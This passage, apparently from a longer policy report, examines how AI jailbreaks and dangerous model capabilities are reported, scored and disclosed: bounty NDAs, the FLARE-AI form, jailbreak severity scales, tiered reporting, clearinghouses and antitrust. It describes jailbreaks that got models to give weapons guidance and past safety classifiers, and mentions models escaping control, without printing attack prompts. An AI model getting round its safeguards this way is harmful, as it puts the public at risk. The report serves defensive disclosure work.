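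When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, they found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them describe a method rather than a particular answer. The button produced no acknowledgement, and Google warned on the form that it might take no action.

SpaceXAI's bounty page tells people to report model problems to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. This was one report to one company, and the staff may have acted on it without answering. But Barton-Cooper couldn't know whether they had, and so had no basis for deciding whether it was safe to publish the jailbreak.

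Anthropic runs two quite different programmes. Its year-round bounty for biological threats is open only to accepted applicants. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a version of the latest model with its live classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic sets each payment using an internal grading rubric.

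The programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open here because government intervention put it under pressure, not because the risk is smaller. Another possible reason is that companies can patch the software flaws a cyber jailbreak exposes, whereas published instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous. That danger would justify keeping the model's answers secret, and perhaps the prompts, but would hardly justify hiding the fact that a jailbreak once existed.

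Good connections only partly solve the problem. FAR.AI knows people at many of the companies, and in Gleave's experience they listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and never guarantee to act. Outsiders without such contacts may struggle even to reach the right team.

### What the agreements forbid, and why

Members of Anthropic's biological programme may say publicly that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose the test questions, the models under test, the design of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA similarly covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

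Neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. A company could buy a report of a jailbreak that works across the industry, repair its own model and leave its competitors' models vulnerable. This might happen without ill intent, simply because nobody was responsible for telling them.

The companies have good reasons to embargo findings and to withhold some details permanently. If a researcher published too early, attackers could use the jailbreak before the developer had blocked it. Publishing Anthropic's test questions would spoil them as a test and might point people towards dangerous subjects. But neither is a reason to make a researcher get permission to say, a year after the fix, that the safeguards had failed.

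Google has a different reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier shows that a developer can deal with a particular technique in weeks, but testers keep finding others quickly, which suggests that the underlying weakness does take longer to fix. Even so, a long wait for a fix is a poor reason to refuse reports, because the developer needs examples to work on it.

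Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may leave reports unanswered partly because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that this worry caused any particular report to go unanswered.

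Restrictive terms can also discourage researchers from reporting flaws to the developer. A researcher who refuses the terms may post the jailbreak on social media, and a less scrupulous one may sell it. Users of the forum Hacker News criticised the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One who was interested in the work said that signing it was a lot to ask, but such comments don't establish how many capable testers stay away.

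Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. The agreement would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period ends. They could also inform governments and any other developer with the same problem.

### FLARE-AI and proposals for a clearinghouse

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that researchers would not have to find and fill in a separate form for each company. They began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longer forms give the recipient more information but discourage people from finishing them.

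The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form does not accept the report and directs them to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

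The program then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. It suggests recipients based on the models named, and the reporter can send the report to any of dozens of developers, public agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter can also download the report without sending it to anyone. By default the server keeps no copy, so attackers who break into it cannot steal a collection of unfixed flaws.

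In the summer of 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, about its reporting form. Security researchers in the group used early versions to report flaws they had already identified. They found ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the team corrected. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

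Easy distribution also makes jailbreaks more likely to leak. Any additional recipient might disclose the method, and some incident databases exist to publish the reports they receive. A reporter who selects every recipient could therefore make a jailbreak public before an embargo is in place.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, delivers reports but cannot make anyone respond to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse whose staff would check who the reporter is, grade the jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Developers would pay for the bounties. For each model, the clearinghouse would publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. CERT/CC could be a starting point, since FLARE-AI already sends reports into its process.

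CNAS would give much of this work to two US government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess the risk and authorise publication. The agencies have expertise and access to secret intelligence that a non-profit would lack. But unless there is also a deadline, requiring authorisation would replace a company's veto over publication with the government's. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, which may put off researchers and developers outside the US.

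### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Whoever receives a report of a flaw has to decide how urgent it is. Developers have mostly rated flaws privately and by their own standards, so one company may give its highest rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. They also have a motive to underrate the severity of flaws, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. The need for a common measure became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was.

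Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a shared standard would help developers sort new findings and explain the danger consistently to governments. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and based the draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published in July, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score the jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

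- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that exposes only a single software flaw scores 0.
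- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0. In between, according to SecurityBrief UK, are techniques that ordinary testing would turn up.

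If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that was easy to use and worked on many tasks would score points on the other three axes even if it gave attackers nothing new.

The total sets the minimum level. Graders may raise the level if they think the calculation understates the danger, for example because a repair is unlikely soon, the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open finding, or it has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. They may not lower it. This stops a company from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to lower it, but protects less well against a company that scores capability gain too low.

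### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that a vast number of programs used to record their activity, and the flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If someone in December 2021 had jailbroken an AI model and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, even an expert attacker would have gained something new. The capability gain would therefore be above zero, and the other axes would count. If the jailbreak could find only this flaw and its discoverer had told only the developer, it would score 0 for both breadth and discoverability, and the total might look modest. Graders could still raise the level, since a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software is one of the draft's grounds for doing so.

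A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell would score CJS-0. The flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops there. The model does the same thing in both cases, but by the later date an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

A CJS level is therefore hard to interpret without its date. Presumably the floor applies only within one assessment, since otherwise no level could fall as tools improved. If so, a jailbreak that a developer left unrepaired could drop in severity just because other models had caught up.

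The baseline also depends on how careful other developers are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, reports that the same attacks on four frontier models found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. If a poorly protected model already gives attackers some kind of help, a jailbreak that extracts the same help from a well-protected model adds little danger. Measuring the extra risk this way is sensible, but it means one company's neglect can lower the official severity of another company's flaw.

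### Other ways to score a jailbreak

CNAS published its own four axes for scoring jailbreaks shortly before Anthropic's draft. Universality is how widely a jailbreak works, from a single prompt, to many prompts in one field, to many prompts across several fields. Depth is whether it keeps working past one exchange, through a long conversation or extended work by an AI agent. Unlocks are the dangerous abilities it makes available, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

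In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum issued version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. The framework scores four components from 0 to 3, and the capability gain score limits how high or low the final rating can be. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* noted a striking resemblance to a draft by Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, but could not confirm that the company was involved. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. It still plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

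| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond what attackers already have | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
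| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |

CNAS's most useful addition is depth, because a model that gives one forbidden answer is less dangerous than one that will carry out an entire attack. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend the jailbreak to longer agentic tasks. A grader using Anthropic's scale might be able to record that difference under capability gain or ease of weaponisation, but would have to think of doing so.

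CNAS does not add its axes into a score. It wants the government's response to match the assessment, ranging from asking for a repair to requiring identity checks or cutting off public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be worthwhile even if the developer could not fully repair the model.

None of these schemes has an axis for the number of companies affected. The company 0DIN, which runs Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, does count them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula with a maximum of 10:

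10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it can be adapted to + 0.30 × quality of the answers)

In the worked example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and gets answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* reports that the company scores hundreds of submissions a month this way. A clearinghouse could use the formula to work out how many developers it had to call. But the formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak that gave them no new ability could still get a high score.

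### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four axes a solid foundation, but warns that organisations could misuse a jailbreak score as they misused CVSS. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the vulnerable machine matters. Organisations nevertheless used it to decide which flaws to fix first, and the article cites research that found this no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS.

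A jailbreak score likewise leaves out where the model is deployed. The same technique might make a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing or make an agent damage a company's production systems. Kumari reports that Microsoft also says an incident's consequences should determine its severity. This objection is strong if businesses use the CJS level to set their own priorities, but it matters less in the case Anthropic mainly had in mind, where attackers open their own accounts and want the model's help against somebody else.

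The discoverability axis lowers a jailbreak's score while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even though someone else may find it at any time. If developers fixed the highest-scoring flaws first, a researcher who kept a jailbreak confidential would wait longer for a fix than one who published it. Developers could avoid this by ignoring discoverability when they set repair deadlines and using it only to judge the immediate danger.

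Who should own the scale is also in question. Techzine objected in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that one company was drafting rules for a whole industry. Anthropic's tests had found that several less capable models could reproduce the results of the reported Fable 5 jailbreak. If those tests were right, the capability gain was close to zero, and the incident that took Fable 5 off the market might have rated no higher than CJS-0. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor, though it admitted that its knowledge was limited. Even so, Anthropic is an awkward choice to define severity because it has just lost an argument about it with its government.

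Moving the work to the Frontier Model Forum spreads authorship across several companies, but their own models will still be the ones graded. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used software security guidelines and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a check that would work no matter who owns the scale. Developers would publish their grading rubric, and a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

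## What should be published, what shared in a closed group, and who decides?

Developers can use a severity grade to judge how urgent a flaw is, but not to decide how much of the evidence each audience should see. Few findings have to be entirely public or entirely secret, because some parts of a report are more dangerous than others. A laboratory can publish the conclusion of a test, share the detailed method with a few other laboratories, and describe the flaw itself only to the people who can fix it.

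### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. If they published these tests in full, outsiders could check and repeat them, but people looking for such help might learn what to ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides a test report among three audiences. Information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there.

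| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, participants' backgrounds, names of the models, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations, and full results on public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
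| 3. Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

A threat model describes who might cause harm and by what steps. Enhancing a model means giving it extra tools or training so that a test shows the most it can do. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their enhancement methods, because a low score is weak evidence of a model's limits if the testers made little effort to enhance it. Others disagreed, and the Forum left these methods in the middle tier.

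The tiers are general advice. The Forum notes that eight of its 18 kinds of information may belong in a different tier if the results are alarming.

### One result, three reports

Suppose a developer tests a model it has already released. It recruits 60 people with little training in biology and asks them to work out why laboratory procedures have failed. Half may use the model and half may use only a search engine. The model's users get 54% of the answers right and the others 31%, while a group of specialists gets 48%. While preparing the test, the testers also accidentally find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's classifier.

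The public report would describe the trial and the participants, and give the three percentages and an overall risk rating with and without safeguards. It would include a sample question with the name of the virus removed. It would state that the answers 60 people gave at a computer are little evidence of what they could do in a laboratory.

Trusted networks would learn which steps of an attack the questions represented, where the model helped most and how the testers had enhanced it. The developer could also tell them that someone had found a weakness in a classifier, without naming the model or the technique. The technique would go to the people repairing the classifier and perhaps to a national security agency. The Forum would allow wider sharing after the repair, or after a set period such as 12 months.

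Deciding whether to name the model is harder. According to the Forum, a report should name a model that is already public, but not one with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. This model is public and has such a weakness. The developer would do best to withhold the name, and probably the findings, until it has repaired the classifier, a delay the Forum recommends for any finding that points to an exploitable weakness.

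If the model's users had scored only 32%, the developer could publish nearly everything. Some experts want extra openness in such cases, because outsiders need to check claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The public record will therefore be more complete for reassuring results than for alarming ones. This has a good safety reason, but it leaves outsiders least able to check the evaluations that matter most. The person who sorts the results into tiers will also usually work for the developer.

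### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

Companies that want to exchange sensitive findings need to agree on what they may send and what the recipients may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all its member companies had signed such an agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged a few briefings, for example to alert researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

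The agreement covers the Forum's three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

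The Forum lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive. For instance, a company may use a competitor's report to improve its tests or to generate training examples that close a known safety gap, but not to make its products more attractive in other ways.

Little is publicly known about how members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security prompts whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" but gave no examples.

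The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had earlier found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. In its updates since then, the Forum hasn't disclosed how many reports members have sent, how quickly, or whether any member withheld something. Because sharing is voluntary, a member could share nothing and still comply fully with the agreement.

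The use of the Forum that journalists have described in most detail also serves the companies' commercial interests. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using it to detect distillation, the training of a new model on another model's outputs. The companies argue that the copies often lack safeguards. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, so the companies would want to stop it even if every copy were safe.

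The main gap in the agreement is that developers outside it receive no warning of a jailbreak that also works on their models. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a system for reporting dual-use capabilities that would not depend on companies choosing to warn one another. A dual-use capability is one that can do good or serious harm, such as finding flaws in software. The researchers interviewed 66 experts and adapted the procedure for reporting software flaws into a system with three roles.

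Finders discover that a model has a dangerous capability. They may be the developer's own staff, hired evaluators, government testers or independent researchers. They report to a coordinator, preferably a US government office, which sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders. Who the defenders are depends on the danger. For a biological capability, they might include the health department and companies that make DNA to order, which could improve their screening of customers' requests. If a model might escape control, the main defender is its developer.

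The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. This works only while attackers either do not know the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. A social media post can reveal the capability, and stolen weights can give attackers the model.

In the paper's main example, a developer finds partway through training that its model is far better than earlier ones at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks. CISA confirms the result and informs the White House, and the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch weaknesses. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

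Project Glasswing followed part of this process in April 2026, with Anthropic choosing the defenders itself. The second example concerns an openly available biological design tool that outside programmers improve. Nobody can withhold that tool, so early reporting could only help governments start work on countermeasures sooner.

Many interviewees said that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. As a result, cautious companies might send the coordinator many trivial reports to avoid liability, while others might stay silent for fear that the legal protections would not cover their reports.

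### What governments have built since

The US has built something similar for software flaws, but not for dangerous capabilities in general. The 2024 proposal relied partly on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan then called for a centre where companies could exchange warnings about AI security. Officials were still discussing the centre in February 2026, and a senior CISA official knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

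A June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury and other departments to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It launched in July under the name Gold Eagle (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Engineers from government and industry check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and work on repairs. Gold Eagle sends its reports to vendors through the platform that the CERT Coordination Center's parent institute runs for ordinary software flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

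If a new model discovered 500 flaws in hospital software, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help get them fixed, but it was not set up to receive reports that a model had gained this ability. The order created a separate, voluntary route for developers to show models to the government before release, under a framework that officials have not published. That route also concerns cyber abilities, so a developer whose model became dangerously good at biology would still have to work out whom to tell.

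CISA's position has weakened too. In the 2024 scenario, it was the agency that confirmed the danger and raised the alarm. CISA helps to run Gold Eagle, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that it was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

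### What developers may leave out of their published reports

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has any of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document. Many also publish a report on each new model. California's SB 53 and a European code of practice now regulate both kinds of document.

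Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may make redactions needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

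A developer could therefore redact a passage on how its classifier recognises dangerous requests, explaining that publishing it would help attackers, but could not redact a bad test result merely because it was embarrassing. It may not need to redact the result, however, because the law requires only summaries, which can leave out details. The main limit on such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

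The European Union relies more on its regulator. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models before putting the model on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

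The public may see much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the commitment to publish summarised versions "as necessary". Under Measure 10.2 of the code, this depends on whether publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The measure lets developers remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and does not require them to mark or explain the gaps. California's rule on redactions is better for readers because they can at least see that something is missing, but the European arrangement makes checking easier because an official receives the full report without having to ask.

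### Safety techniques

The Forum's caution about evaluations is poorly suited to safety techniques, which protect the public most when every developer uses them. Publication also lets other researchers discover that a technique doesn't work before companies rely on it.

Developers have security and commercial reasons to keep techniques to themselves. An attacker who knows exactly how a classifier was trained may find it easier to evade. Some safety work also improves the product. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots less harmful and much more useful, and a classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests is more attractive to customers.

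The security argument can justify withholding the examples and settings behind a particular classifier, but it seldom justifies withholding the general method, which other developers could use to build their own classifiers. The commercial argument explains companies' behavior better than it justifies that behavior to the public.

Recent practice roughly follows this division. In January 2025 Anthropic published its method for training classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, but did not release the classifiers that protect its own models. OpenAI went further that October and released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks material against rules the user writes. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published a method for filtering information about dangerous biology out of training data, along with models trained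 on the filtered data.

The Forum keeps training data details in its private tier, though it suggests that developers might say publicly what they have excluded, such as virology. Its members have also exchanged safety protocols that outsiders have not seen. Secrecy is reasonable for a protocol that lists dangerous prompts, but when a technique would be safe for anyone to have, sharing it only within the group excludes the smaller developers who most need help.

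### How the US government decides whether to reveal a software flaw

Intelligence agencies have long faced a similar choice. If the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the vendor, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign computers. The US government makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017.

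An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or retain it, to the NSA, which runs the secretariat. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to object. A board from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and the CIA, tries to settle any dispute by consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

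The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attack would do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and policing, and also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven working days. Each year, the board must reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret.

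The deadlines and the yearly review are worth copying. But everyone on the board works for the government, the NSA is both the secretariat and a leading user of retained flaws, and agreements with foreign partners or contractors can keep a flaw from being disclosed at all. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw against unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

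### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. The work could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but it might also help someone start a pandemic. After both teams had submitted papers to leading journals, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them.

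In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government would give those details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. The plan was much like the Forum's division between public and trusted readers, but nobody had built a system for sharing the details this way. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in many countries and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. US export rules exempt research intended for open publication, and a version for selected readers might have lost that exemption.

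A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that the plan was impractical and favoured full publication after a delay. The US board met again in March to consider revised papers and new information. Fouchier explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and officials described how the mutations could help with surveillance. The board then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by June, though the Dutch government first made Fouchier obtain an export licence. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce a vote for publication.

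Unlike the flaw-disclosure process, the board had members from outside the government and gave reasons the public could read. But its review came after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described the results at a conference, and its recommendation for limited sharing was useless because there was no channel for it. An AI developer that waits for an alarming result before choosing its trusted readers will have the same problem, probably with less time. Before running the test, it can decide who will receive the results, on what terms, and when the next review will be.

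### Secrecy can also hide embarrassment

The people who decide whether to withhold a finding are often the ones it would embarrass. Developers may sincerely believe that publishing details of a failed safeguard is dangerous and also be glad that customers won't read about it, without knowing which reason led them to withhold the details.

A developer can usually disclose that a safeguard failed, how badly it failed, and how long the repair took without revealing how the jailbreak works. A developer that withholds even those facts should have to explain why.

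Outside review helps when the reviewer sees the full text and does not depend on the developer for future work. In principle, the EU's AI Office meets both conditions. California's five-year retention rule is weaker because it preserves the evidence but does not require anyone to review it. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. The influenza board could only advise, although the journals would have found its advice hard to ignore.

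Time limits shift the burden of proof to those who want to keep a finding secret. For example, a finding could become public after 12 months unless someone gives a fresh reason to withhold it. The limit should allow exceptions, since a recipe for a pathogen may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but the person who asked for secrecy should not be the one who decides to extend the secrecy. The government's yearly review of software flaws it has kept secret is a milder version, in which it has to reconsider its decision but need not publish anything.

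Aggregate statistics can show a pattern without revealing any particular finding. A developer could report that it withheld 12 of 80 serious findings last year, for a median of five months, and that three were past their review date. The figures have to include the withheld findings. A 2019 law requires US intelligence officials to count the software flaws they disclose, and their first public count, released in 2025, gave 39 for 2023. It left out how many the government had retained, so readers could not tell whether 39 was most of the total or a small fraction.

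### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and private plaintiffs who prove their case can collect three times their losses. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak does not restrict competition, but agreeing to delay a product, refusing to serve the same customers or discussing prices might. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

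Mondaq points to firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that exchange cyber threat information from antitrust claims. That law was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. It might cover a jailbreak that lets people attack computers, but is unlikely to cover a test result about biology. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new government council for infrastructure companies lacks the liability protections that let executives discuss incidents candidly in its predecessor.

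Legal uncertainty alone can discourage cooperation. People familiar with the exchange of information on distillation told reporters that it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

Courts also have good reason to be suspicious when competitors say their agreements protect the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls. The companies settled without admitting it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. A court is therefore unlikely to accept safety as a complete defence for an agreement among AI developers to compete less.

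On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

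The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and similar public statements are usually not enough to prove one. But the companies were also talking in private. Two days before the lawsuit, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI had been cooperating with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* described talks about common standards. Such talks are not illegal in themselves, but the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask about them.

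The three companies have continued with their plans. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that their authority would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, which is a large part of why courts have protected such arrangements from antitrust suits. The AI companies, however, intend to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hope to launch by early 2027.

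A general exemption would remove the legal risk, but it would also protect agreements to delay costly safeguards. Written guidance could instead approve the exchange of particular information, such as reports of jailbreaks, test methods and dangerous capabilities, while leaving release dates, prices and the choice of customers under the ordinary rules.

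## How does staged release choose who gets a capability first?

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a dangerous capability first to the people who can repair what it threatens. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the organisations that write the software get it first, so they can find and fix flaws in their own code before others have access. The developer admits more users as the flaws are fixed, or once it has safeguards that block the dangerous capability and let the public use the rest of the model.

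The head start is only worth something if the first users make the repairs before attackers get the same ability.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

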